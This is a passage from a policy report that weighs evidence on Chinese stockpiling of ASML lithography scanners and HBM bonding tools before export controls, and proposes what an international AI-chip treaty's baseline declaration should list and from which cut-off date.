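Imports should also fall after a stockpiling rush, because buyers already have what they would have bought later. The customs totals up to 2025 show no such fall. Imports in early 2024 were above those of the same months in both earlier years, and 2025 was higher again. Perhaps buyers in 2023 were mostly meeting current needs, or perhaps they never stopped stockpiling, because each control was followed by rumours of another. Annual totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

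The fall in ASML's Chinese sales in 2026 is more promising evidence of stockpiling, but it has several possible causes. A year earlier, chief executive Christophe Fouquet had predicted that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower" in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. The article attributed this to weaker buying by local chipmakers and the United States' withdrawal of fast-track licensing for foreign-owned plants in China. Only the weaker local buying could reflect a stockpile. Strong demand for AI chips elsewhere also raised ASML's total sales, which lowers China's share even if Chinese sales hold steady.

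Imports could also fall because Chinese plants are buying more domestic tools. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic equipment made up 35 percent of their purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, and that plants adding capacity must now buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. If the domestic share of all purchases rose from 35 to 50 percent and total spending stayed the same, imports would drop by 23 percent even if no plant used stockpiled machines. Domestic tools can't explain much of the fall in lithography imports, because they made up only 18 percent of lithography purchases and were mostly less advanced. The trade publication Capacity put reported output of Chinese immersion machines, the type that competes with ASML's, at five, with 20 projected for 2027.

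Uninstalled tools are the most direct evidence of stockpiling, but data on them is the hardest to get. Ball (2025), of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that once permitted lithography machines enter China, they are "either stockpiled or diverted to more advanced production lines". His claim leaves out the legitimate production for which the Dutch government licensed the machines, and he didn't say how many were stockpiled or diverted. Toolmakers could count the uninstalled machines, since their engineers usually do the installation and they know how many machines they have shipped but not yet set up.

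### The count of 343 lithography machines

In autumn 2026, two claims about ASML machines in China circulated together, although they came from different reports and measured different things. One was that Chinese plants held about 340 immersion scanners, and the other was that they had three years' supply. An immersion scanner projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer through a thin layer of water, which allows finer detail. It uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and is the most advanced lithography machine China can buy, because ASML is not allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines there.

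The count of 343 comes from a report of 26 September 2026 by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank. Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, wrote it with Saif Khan, a former White House technology adviser. Lianhe Zaobao's account gives the breakdown:

| ASML model | Imported by Chinese-owned plants, 2012 to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | About 270 |
| NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, more advanced | 28 |
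| Older models | About 45 |
| Total | About 343 |

Brown and Khan's total of 343 covers immersion DUV machines imported into China over 14 years. It leaves out foreign-owned plants and doesn't subtract machines that were retired or re-exported. Many of the 343 have been making chips for years, so the headline of Shilov (2026), *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, is wrong to call them all stockpiled. The total also doesn't cover all of ASML's equipment in China, where the company's country manager said in 2023 that about 1,400 of its lithography and measuring machines were installed.

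The purchases of 2024 and 2025 are a better place to look for a stockpile. Brown and Khan estimate that Chinese-owned plants imported about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. These 179 machines are about half of the 14-year total. China's share of ASML's immersion shipments was 26 percent in 2022 and 60 to 70 percent from early 2024 to early 2026.

These shares can be used to estimate how many of the 179 machines were extra purchases. If the 179 were 65 percent of ASML's immersion shipments, the company shipped about 275 in the two years. At its 2022 share of 26 percent, China would have received 72, which makes the excess 107. But ASML had been filling less than half of Chinese orders, so 26 percent may understate China's normal demand. At twice that share, China would have received 143, and the excess would be only 36. About 35 to 110 of the machines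 were therefore probably extra purchases. The estimate is rough because the shares cover all immersion models and possibly foreign-owned plants too.

The claim of three years' supply comes from the Financial Times. According to Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik*, the newspaper reported that memory makers, including CXMT and the flash-memory company YMTC, had enough ASML machines for the capacity they planned to add over the next three years. This is the best public evidence of uninstalled tools, since machines already in use could hardly equip new production lines. The claim does not cover SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors.

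The estimate of three years' supply also depends on the companies' expansion plans. YMTC wants to double its output. If it expanded at half the planned speed, the same machines would last six years, and if it could not get enough etching tools, it would use the stockpiled machines even more slowly. The number of machines would be a more useful estimate, because outsiders could then recalculate how long the stockpile would last when the plans change.

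Brown and Khan want a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China, and a large count helps their case. Their estimate of each machine's output matters more for AI than the total. They think one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped Chinese plant could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year. At that rate, seven machines could have produced the processor dies for all 653,000 of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimates Huawei shipped in 2025. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from another Washington think tank, similarly projects that the existing fleet will be able to print millions of advanced dies in 2026. If these estimates are even roughly right, memory, yields and other tools limit Chinese AI chip production more than the number of scanners does.

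### Service and spare parts

A scanner must align each layer of a chip with the layers beneath it to within a few nanometres. Its laser parts wear out and its settings drift, so engineers regularly replace components and recalibrate it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would begin to degrade after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source, so the figure is best treated as a rough guess. If it is right, loss of service would begin to hurt production well before three years' supply of machines ran out.

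Machines still in storage may be even more vulnerable to a loss of service than those in use. They have to be assembled and tested before they can print anything, and Chinese engineers have much less experience with that than with running installed machines. A company worried about losing service would therefore do better to install its scanners early, even if it has little work for them.

The life of a tool stock depends on whichever essential part runs out first. For each part, the time is:

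T = S / (K × p)

If K machines are running and each uses p of a certain part a year, S spares in storage will last S/(Kp) years. For example, if 100 scanners each use four of a certain laser component a year, 600 spares will last a year and a half.

Owners can also strip some machines to keep others going, but this helps for long only with parts that rarely fail. Stripping 20 of the 100 scanners yields 20 laser components, enough to run the other 80 for about three weeks. If a different part lasts ten years on average, the 80 machines need only eight a year, so the 20 stripped machines supply enough for two and a half years. A large surplus of scanners can therefore partly replace a stock of spare parts.

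Dependence on foreign parts varies widely by type of tool. SemiWiki's *China's hoard of chip-making tools* quotes an industry source on Chinese copies of Lam's etchers: "The spare parts for our machines work as the spare parts for their machines". An embargo on parts for those etchers would probably cause delays and some loss of quality. Chinese firms supplied more than 40 percent of etching and deposition equipment in 2025, so they also have engineers who understand such machines.

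Lithography is much harder to replace. Even the leading Chinese scanner uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to make immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*). Three years' supply of machines would cover a two-year wait but fall two years short of a five-year one. In either case, the stored machines would need parts throughout.

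Foreign support can also make an old machine more capable. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes how Chinese chipmakers have enhanced older immersion tools to make chips close to the leading edge. AEI wants the United States and its allies to restrict upgrades as well as new sales. A count of machines by model can therefore understate what a plant can produce.

ASML is still allowed to service its machines in China, and it has strong commercial reasons to continue. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That is about three-quarters of the revenue ASML expected from China in 2026, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines. Chinese owners have a strong reason to buy parts before the MATCH Act can restrict servicing. Those purchases may be harder to spot than purchases of scanners, since a crate of laser components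 costs far less than a machine.

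## Judging whether packaging and stacking tools were stockpiled

Evidence on China's back-end equipment is much weaker than the count of 343 lithography machines. Most reports of Chinese companies buying tools to stack memory rely on unnamed sources, often at second or third hand. Based on these reports, the memory maker CXMT probably bought HBM tools before it could use them, but the reports don't give quantities. They are too weak to show that anyone stockpiled TC bonders, the machines that join the dies in a stack.

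Rising purchases suggest stockpiling only if the buyer expected a control on the tool, bought more beforehand, and received more than it could install. If no control was pending, the buyer may have been expanding.

### What CXMT bought

By May 2024 CXMT had ordered and received some American and Japanese equipment suitable for making and testing HBM, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*. The article cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, and CXMT did not immediately comment. One chip industry executive said CXMT was keen to get crucial HBM equipment that "isn't currently subject to export controls", although its HBM technology wasn't ready for mass production.

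That remark suggests both a motive and a purchase ahead of need. But developing HBM requires tools, so buying enough for a pilot line isn't stockpiling. CXMT may also have been catching up on purchases delayed by the US controls of October 2022. Nikkei Asia reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and other American suppliers had held licences to ship it production tools since mid-2023.

These purchases came before 11 June 2024, when the press first reported a planned HBM control. Grunewald and Akula date the first signals earlier, to about nine months before the December announcement, which would put at least some of the purchases after those signals. Either way, CXMT could have guessed that another round of controls was coming.

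Patel and colleagues make a much larger claim, that CXMT "stockpiled years of tools in 2024" because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. The United States never listed the company, which Grunewald and Akula attribute to extensive Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron. They say Tokyo Electron gets 45 percent of its revenue from China.

A better way to detect stockpiling is to compare CXMT's purchases with those of Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants in China, whose owners had no reason to expect a listing. Comparing covered tools with uncovered ones wouldn't reveal it, because a company that fears being listed has reason to stock up on every kind of foreign tool.

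Patel and colleagues don't say which tools CXMT stockpiled or how they know. They also write that in September 2025 CXMT had not yet built out the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. CXMT could have had a stockpile and still lacked this tooling if most of the stockpile was front-end equipment for ordinary DRAM. Tools for ordinary DRAM and tools for HBM are hard to separate because many machines have overlapping uses, as ChinaTalk points out in *Export Controls and HBM*.

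How long the tools would last depends on how fast CXMT was growing, and Patel and colleagues give conflicting forecasts. They expected CXMT to go from just over 250,000 wafers a month to 300,000 by the end of 2025, but elsewhere forecast 257,000 for 2026. CXMT was quickly installing any tools it had stored if the first forecast is right, but installing very few if the second is. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, but that analysis may draw on the same research, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

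### Hanmi's sales and the reported halt

The South Korean company Hanmi Semiconductor is the largest maker of TC bonders for HBM. TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025) cites a report in the Korean outlet New Daily, based on industry sources, that Hanmi supplied these bonders to Chinese customers in 2024. But in 2024 TrendForce relayed a Chosun Daily report that Hanmi supplied them only to SK Hynix and Micron. The reports could both be right if the Chinese deliveries began later that year. That timing would fit either a rush to buy before the December controls or a new customer's first order.

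Neither report names a Chinese customer, though knowing the customer would help in judging whether a control was expected. The December 2024 rule imposed no countrywide licence requirement on TC bonders, and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't mention them in its summary of the tools it was restricting. But some buyers faced a stricter rule. Rhodium Group notes that the sixteen entities subject to the broadest controls on foreign-made tools included XMC, the HBM-developing subsidiary of the flash-memory company YMTC. A Korean bonder could therefore need a US licence if it was going to XMC but not to CXMT. This may be why Patel and colleagues describe Hanmi's bonders for HBM3 as restricted.

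In April 2025 TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cited a Money Today report that Chinese orders for bonders were rising as the country made more HBM2. A month later, the trade publication EE Times China reported that Hanmi had told Chinese customers it would stop shipping, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025), which discussed the consequences only "if confirmed".

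Chinese buyers had a specific reason to hurry that spring. Grunewald and Akula mention reports from May 2025 that US officials were considering adding CXMT to the Entity List, though they later seem to have shelved the plan. But a company making more HBM2 needs more bonders anyway, and without quantities nobody can separate stockpiling from expansion. If Hanmi did stop shipping, the date it stopped matters more for estimating its sales than any government's enforcement date.

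If Hanmi did halt bonder sales to China, the halt did not cover all its models for long. In March 2026 the company exhibited two new 2.5D bonders in Shanghai, which attach processors and finished HBM stacks to an interposer. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026) reported that Chinese and Taiwanese chip manufacturers had requested the equipment and would soon receive it. Hanmi could have been selling these bonders in China while withholding the machines that build the stacks.

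### What suppliers' revenue can show

Hanmi's high share of overseas sales does not necessarily indicate Chinese buying. Overseas customers accounted for as much as 90 percent of its sales in the first quarter of 2025, but Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"... Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat* (2025) linked this to demand from Micron, an American company. DIGITIMES reported that half of Hanmi's sales in the first half of 2025 went to Taiwan, where Micron was preparing to produce HBM.

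These figures do set a ceiling on Hanmi's sales to China. Hanmi's 2025 revenue was 576.7 billion won (Digital Today, 2026). Fourth-quarter revenue was 83.0 billion, down 50.1 percent from the third quarter, so the third quarter brought in about 166 billion and the first half about 327 billion. If half of the first-half revenue came from Taiwan, all other customers together paid about 164 billion won. A bonder typically costs around 3 billion won, or about $2 million, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*. At that price, China can have bought at most about 55 bonders from Hanmi in those six months. The true number must be much lower, because Hanmi also had Korean customers and sold other equipment.

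Hanmi has only a few large customers, so its total revenue can swing sharply for reasons unrelated to China. In August, DIGITIMES reported that SK Hynix was signaling weaker demand for bonders. The fall in the fourth quarter could reflect that weaker demand rather than a slump after a stockpiling rush.

Contract filings also miss smaller orders. 이 (2026) reported in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* that Hanmi had begun supplying a Taiwanese chipmaker without disclosing the buyer or the size of the deal, which was probably just below the level at which Korean companies must report a contract. A Chinese customer ordering a few machines at a time could also stay out of the filings.

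Export statistics combine those small orders with everything else. South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 42.4 percent to $1.4 billion in 2024, according to figures that TrendForce took from Nikkei Asia. An industry expert estimated that about half went to Chinese memory companies and the rest to Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. If the split was the same in 2023, Chinese memory companies bought about $700 million of Korean tools in 2024, up from about $490 million. But this increase covers every type of tool and doesn't show whether the companies installed what they bought.

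Quarterly sales to China from several back-end suppliers would be a better test. Disco makes grinders and saws, Towa makes molding equipment, and Besi and ASMPT make bonders. If all four had sold unusually large amounts to China in late 2024 and unusually little in early 2025, stockpiling would be the most likely explanation. If only the bonder makers' sales had jumped, HBM would be a more likely cause than general packaging growth.

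### JCET and the packaging boom

JCET, China's largest chip packaging company, reportedly bought Korean TC bonders of the type used for twelve-die HBM3E. Nomad76 attributes this to Money Today in *China Rumored to Acquire 12-High HBM3E Bonders Through Korean Companies*, but does not give the number of machines or the purchase date. The article also gives a reason to buy them that is unrelated to stockpiling: more advanced bonders improve yields even on simpler HBM.

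JCET's expansion is better documented because the company announced it. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) reported plans for a 7.8 billion yuan packaging and testing plant in Shanghai, after first-quarter profit rose 43 percent on demand from AI computing. A company with growing profits and a new plant to equip would be buying packaging tools even without the threat of export controls.

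The same is true of most Chinese demand for packaging tools in 2026. Chiang reported in *China 2.5D packaging demand surges, supporting Korean backend equipment growth* that demand was running ahead of expectations because of both AI deployment and tighter restrictions on American suppliers. The restrictions could have led customers to switch to Korean suppliers without buying more tools overall. The MATCH Act's original text singled out TSV tools, so it gave buyers of bonders less reason to hurry.

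Buyers also had a commercial reason to order early. Hanmi warned that demand for its bonders could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*). Chinese customers who ordered in 2026 to avoid that shortage would raise sales just as customers worried about controls would.

| Purchase | Source | Control expected? | More buying beforehand? | More than the buyer could install? |
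|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM tools, by May 2024 | Unnamed sources | Only in general terms | Purchases reported, without amounts | Possibly, since its HBM wasn't ready |
| CXMT's tools of all kinds, 2024 | Patel and colleagues, method not given | Yes, an Entity List entry | Reportedly | Reportedly, by years |
| Hanmi's bonders, 2024 | Unnamed sources | Depends on the customer | Not known | Not known |
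| JCET's advanced bonders | One Korean news report | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Packaging tools, 2026 | Hanmi and the trade press | Less clearly than for TSV tools | Yes, but AI demand also rose | No sign of it |

Only CXMT's purchases in 2024 come close to meeting all three conditions. CXMT probably built up a stock of tools that year, with a chance of perhaps 80%. The chance that the stock included more bonders than CXMT could use is closer to 50%. Reports conflict on how soon it could have used them. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, dated the start of CXMT's HBM2 mass production to late 2024, while Downing reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume even in late November 2026. If output stayed that small, even a modest purchase of bonders in 2024 would have been more than CXMT needed.

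### Converting bonders into stacks

A count of bonders can be converted into the number of stacks they could make in a year:

N = B × r × h × y / d

N is the number of working stacks, B the number of bonders, r the number of dies each bonder places per hour, h its operating hours per year, y the share of finished stacks that work, and d the number of dies per stack. Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash* says bonding is repeated 8 to 12 times per stack. This report earlier used an estimate of 70 percent for CXMT's stacking yield. CXMT's yield for individual dies is much lower, but it doesn't belong in this formula if the company tests its dies before stacking and discards the bad ones.

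Assuming a speed of 500 dies an hour and 6,000 operating hours a year, one bonder making eight-die stacks would produce 500 × 6,000 × 0.7 / 8, or about 260,000 working stacks a year. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Stacks per bonder per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dies placed per hour | 100 to 1,000 | 53,000 to 525,000 |
| Operating hours per year | 4,000 to 8,000 | 175,000 to 350,000 |
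| Stacking yield | 50% to 90% | 188,000 to 338,000 |
| Dies per stack | 12 to 8 | 175,000 to 263,000 |

Placement speed matters most because it could plausibly vary tenfold, while the other inputs vary by a factor of two or less. The number of bonders is at least as uncertain, and any error in it changes the result proportionally.

Worldwide bonder sales provide a rough check on the assumed speed. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that Hanmi earned about 366 billion won from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, and that the research firm TechInsights put its market share at 71.2 percent. At 3 billion won each, the whole industry would have sold about 170 bonders in nine months, or about 230 a year. At 500 dies an hour, the bonders sold in a year could make 60 million stacks annually, similar to Samsung's estimated capacity at the end of 2024, which is believable for an industry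 growing so fast. At 5,000 dies an hour, they would add ten times Samsung's capacity in one year, which is far too much.

On the same assumptions, CXMT would need eight bonders to make the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026. It would need 38 if each bonder placed 100 dies an hour, and four if each placed 1,000. Eight bonders would cost about $16 million, roughly 1 percent of South Korea's 2024 exports of chip tools to China and 4 percent of Hanmi's revenue that year. A purchase this small could easily go unnoticed in trade data and company accounts. The ceiling of 55 bonders is too high to rule out a stockpile, since that many could make about 14 million stacks a year.

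### Older and Chinese-made bonders

Patel and colleagues argue that restricting the newest bonders achieves little because manufacturers can run older ones more slowly without adding much to costs. The arithmetic supports this. At half the assumed speed, CXMT would need about eight more machines to make 2 million stacks a year. If each machine cost 3 billion won and lasted five years, the extra machines would add about $1.50 to the cost of each stack, around 1 percent of the likely price of the HBM2E that China bought from Samsung.

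Lower yield would be a much bigger problem than lower speed, because a failed stack usually wastes eight good dies. Making 2 million working stacks takes about 23 million good dies at a 70 percent stacking yield and 32 million at 50 percent. At CXMT's estimated die yield and the 580 dies per wafer assumed earlier, the difference is about 45,000 wafers a year. According to TrendForce, EE Times China expected the most immediate effect of a Hanmi halt to be slower growth in China's HBM capacity, but also warned that yield problems could raise wafer costs by nearly 30 percent. If that means 30 percent more wafers per working stack, it corresponds to a drop in stacking yield from 70 to 54 percent.

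Bonders also need support from their makers. Hanmi had about 60 engineers stationed at SK Hynix until it recalled them in April 2025. TrendForce says many saw the recall as a protest against SK Hynix's purchases from a rival. Without such help, a Chinese plant would probably get fewer operating hours and lower yields from each machine.

EE Times China named only one Chinese competitor to Hanmi, PrecisioNext, whose Loong bonders were still unproven in mass production in May 2025. The bonders supported only a few processes, such as TC-NCF, in which the machine presses dies together with a film of adhesive between them. This may matter less than it seems, because SEMES, an affiliate that supplies Samsung with bonders, specializes in the same process, so a manufacturer can make HBM with TC-NCF alone. It is less clear whether the Loong machines can perform the process reliably thousands of times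 a day.

Broad market figures for Chinese packaging tools are a poor guide to bonders. CSET found that Chinese toolmakers increased their share of the world market for advanced packaging tools by four percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 7 percent. But that category excludes TC bonders. CSET groups them with other bonding tools under conventional assembly and packaging equipment, where Chinese companies lost share. The data also don't cover where suppliers sold their tools, so they don't show how many Chinese-made bonders Chinese plants bought.

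Bonders bought in 2024 may stay useful longer than their buyers expected. ZDNet Korea reported that the industry's standards body was considering raising the height limit for HBM from about 775 to 900 micrometres, which could delay by five years the large-scale use of hybrid bonding, the technology expected to replace these bonders.

### Why bonders alone don't make HBM

A plant that owns bonders may not be making HBM, since some TC bonders only attach finished chips to interposers. Making HBM also takes other steps, and a company's output can't exceed the capacity of the slowest one. If CXMT had enough bonders for 5 million stacks a year but could etch TSVs for only 2 million, it could make at most 2 million.

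These steps can be split among several companies. According to Patel and colleagues, the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu were building capacity to add TSVs to CXMT's wafers and stack the dies. Estimating HBM capacity therefore requires adding up the equipment for each step across all three companies, then finding the slowest step. Counting only CXMT's bonders would miss the stacks that JCET and Tongfu could make. The bonder total for all three companies also has to be checked against the supply of DRAM dies, because on its own it could greatly overstate China's output.

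## Deciding what a treaty's baseline declaration must cover, and from what date

An agreement that limits AI chips, or their production, needs a starting count. In a baseline declaration, each party lists the controlled items it holds on an agreed cut-off date, and inspectors check every later change against that list. Arms control treaties have long worked this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties provided inventories of their capital ships.

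A party that declares only its finished accelerators can keep undeclared parts for making more. Huawei probably entered 2026 with about 2 million usable foreign HBM stacks, enough for 200,000 Ascend 910Cs. Even if each did only half the work of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator often used as a unit of computing power, together they would match 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size could reach their proposed limit on a single training run in under three hours. Huawei may have used up that stock during 2026, but any party could build up another before a treaty begins.

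Hidden memory is useful only with hidden processor dies and somewhere to package them. For the 910C, which has two dies and eight stacks, the number of accelerators a party could build outside the count is:

A = y × min(D / 2, H / 8)

If inspectors could be sure that a party had no hidden dies, they could ignore hidden memory stacks, and vice versa. They can never be sure of either, so a declaration that covers both is safer, because a party would then have to hide both.

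### What the main proposals would have parties declare

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Article V of their draft treaty gives each party 120 days from entry into force to register every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and each party must update it at least every 90 days.

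This register lists chips, so a stockpile of loose HBM wouldn't appear in it. Under Article VI of the draft, monitoring of new chips begins where companies make the HBM and processor dies, and continues through packaging. Packaging tools count as chip manufacturing equipment, and anyone selling or transferring such equipment, even within one country, needs the consent of both the United States and China. But these rules apply to production and transfers after the treaty begins, so they wouldn't cover an HBM stack that Samsung made in 2024, or a bonder already in a Chinese warehouse, until its owner sold it or took it to a monitored plant.

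*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare any AI clusters they own with thousands of chips, and how they use them. Inspectors would check that the declarations are correct and complete. The declarations would not cover loose memory or packaging tools. The paper mentions rules on making and acquiring AI hardware only as a costly way to gain time, so counting memory would be an addition to its scheme.

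*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to covering memory. It proposes a registry in which chip manufacturers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers report their production and sales. If memory makers count as suppliers, Samsung would have to report how many stacks it sold to China, which would settle most of the argument over the 13 million figure. But sales records don't show how much the buyers have left. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of transfers, limited to the most advanced AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census of existing stock, based on chipmakers' records, but it also covers only chips.

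Most proposals share this gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also argue that if a treaty tracks every new chip from the fab onwards, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only at the start. This holds only if all later chips come from monitored fabs, and a party with hidden dies, memory stacks and a packaging line could keep adding accelerators for years without a fab.

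### Which goods to list

The declaration should first list loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory, with their generation, capacity, maker and location. The accelerator register already covers stacks inside finished accelerators, so including them here would count them twice. But memory can also be in unregistered packages, such as unfinished accelerators or the simple processors that carried Samsung stacks into China around the time of the ban. The simplest rule is to count all memory as loose unless it is inside a registered accelerator.

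A company could hide working memory by reporting more failed packages than it had. Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and would ban owners from salvaging components without permission. The same rules would suit failed packages.

A declaration should also list unpackaged processor dies, including those on uncut wafers. Such stocks can be large, as with the dies that Huawei reportedly obtained from TSMC. The declaration should likewise list DRAM dies already prepared for stacking, since anyone with a few bonders could turn them into HBM.

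Copying the US export control list for tools would be a mistake, because its countrywide requirements leave out TC bonders and grinders. A few bonders can make millions of stacks, so the declaration should cover every bonder, whether or not its owner says it is used for HBM. It should list crated machines separately from installed ones, because crated machines add to future output rather than current output. They are also easier to check, since a bonder in a crate is clearly not running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about AI chips piled on a table instead of mounted in server racks.

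Front-end tools are much harder to list, since the same machines make chips for cars and phones. The MIRI draft's definition of manufacturing equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching, measuring and testing machines, and leaves the full list to an annex. Because a list of every machine would be very long, parties could instead report each plant's capacity and individually list only the lithography machines and TSV etchers.

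The declaration can leave out most spare parts, because parts that keep machines running don't create hidden production if inspectors already know about the machines. The exception is a set of parts complete enough to assemble an extra machine. Listing the major modules, such as a scanner's light source or a bonder's placement head, would reveal such a set without a count of every valve.

### The smallest quantity to report

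The MIRI draft contains a usable threshold for memory. It requires parties to register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in computing speed or memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Eighty HBM2E stacks hold the same amount, enough for ten 910Cs. If the treaty applied this limit to loose memory as well, parties couldn't avoid reporting memory by leaving it unpackaged. A limit in gigabytes also wouldn't need changing for each generation of memory. With twelve-die HBM3E, 36 stacks would exceed it.

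Applying such a low limit to finished chips is a burden because universities and small companies own them too. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the whole register, but according to its appendix, clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents are expected to take up to two years. Loose HBM should be quicker to register because few organisations besides chip designers, packaging firms, memory makers and distributors have a use for it.

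A higher limit would leave room for evasion. Baker and colleagues' scope of thousands of chips corresponds to at least 8,000 stacks. Fifty companies with slightly fewer than that each could hold almost 400,000 between them, enough for nearly 40,000 accelerators. Any limit should apply to an owner's total holdings, not to each warehouse. Otherwise one company could keep 79 HBM2E stacks in each of a thousand warehouses and report none.

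### Smuggled goods

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They don't explain how they reached this range, but if it is right, those chips contain 8 to 80 million gigabytes of HBM. Huawei's 2 million old stacks would hold 32 million gigabytes. A declaration that excludes smuggled goods could therefore omit more memory than the whole legal stockpile contains.

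An owner who declares smuggled memory risks losing it, exposing the supplier and facing American sanctions. A treaty can reduce these risks by letting owners declare goods without saying where they came from, and by barring parties from using a declaration as evidence in export control cases. Both protections would have to be limited to past purchases that the owner declares within a fixed period. Such an amnesty is probably justified, because knowing how much memory exists is much more useful to a treaty than prosecuting a few smugglers. But it rewards people for breaking the rules and may encourage future smugglers to expect another.

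Governments could also offer owners financial incentives. Scher and colleagues suggest buying the chips, or letting owners keep using them in monitored facilities with subsidized electricity. The right price for memory is hard to set. If a government paid China's high grey-market price, smugglers would bring in more to sell to it, but if it paid the ordinary price, owners who had bought on the grey market would take a heavy loss. Paying only for memory made before the cut-off date would limit the smuggling, if markings on the parts show when they were made.

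Some kinds of policing would also conflict with an amnesty. The MIRI proposal includes sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of AI chips. An owner who knows about these may suspect that a genuine offer to buy memory is a trap. Governments should therefore delay stings until the amnesty has ended.

### A sample declaration

The next table shows a declaration by an imaginary party, with invented quantities.

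| Item | Quantity on the cut-off date | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in use | 900,000 | Model, memory, site, serial numbers |
| Accelerators in storage, including broken ones | 50,000 | Model, memory, site, serial numbers |
| Loose HBM2E stacks, 16 GB | 1,000,000 | Maker, site, lot numbers |
| Loose HBM3E stacks, 24 GB | 20,000 | Maker, site, lot numbers |
| Stacks in unfinished or failed packages | 400,000 | Accelerator model, stage of assembly, site |
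| Stacks attached to other processors | 50,000 | Processor, site |
| Unpackaged processor dies | 300,000 | Design, manufacturer, whether tested |
| DRAM dies prepared for stacking | 2,000,000 | Maker, generation, whether tested |
| TC bonders | 40 installed, 10 crated | Model, serial number, site |
| TSV etchers | 25 installed, 5 crated | Model, serial number, site |
| Major spare modules | 60 | Tool they fit, site |

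These figures show how many accelerators the party could add from stock. If the dies are for the 910C and the packaging yield is 80 percent, each working accelerator uses up an average of ten stacks and 2.5 dies. The million loose HBM2E stacks would supply 100,000 accelerators and use 250,000 of the 300,000 dies. A declaration that covered only finished chips would not show that the party could expand its fleet by about a tenth without making any new memory or dies.

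### Three possible cut-off dates

The cut-off date matters most if parties may keep whatever they declare, or if the treaty sets later limits in proportion to it. Suppose a party holds 2 million stacks when the press first reports the talks, then adds 100,000 more a month than it uses. The parties sign after one year, and the treaty enters into force a year later. The party would declare 2 million stacks if the cut-off date fell just before the talks became public, 3.2 million if it was the date of signature, and 4.4 million if it was the date of entry into force. The last date would give it enough extra memory for 240,000 accelerators.

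| Cut-off date | Buying it invites | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | During both the talks and ratification | A current inventory |
| Signature | During the talks | An inventory on the day, then a log of receipts and use until inspections begin |
| Before the talks became public | Little, if later purchases bring no advantage | Past orders, deliveries, production and losses, possibly over several years |

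Using entry into force as the baseline date requires the least paperwork, because inspectors can compare the declared list with the goods a party holds. The MIRI draft in effect uses this date or a slightly later one, since the register is due within 120 days of entry into force. Its ban on splitting up or concealing clusters also starts only at entry into force, so a party could spend the whole ratification period rearranging its holdings.

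Setting the baseline at the date of signature removes the incentive to buy more during ratification, but inspectors may not be able to enter until much later. By then the party will have used some memory and received more, and inspectors will have only the party's own log to reconcile what they find with what it declared.

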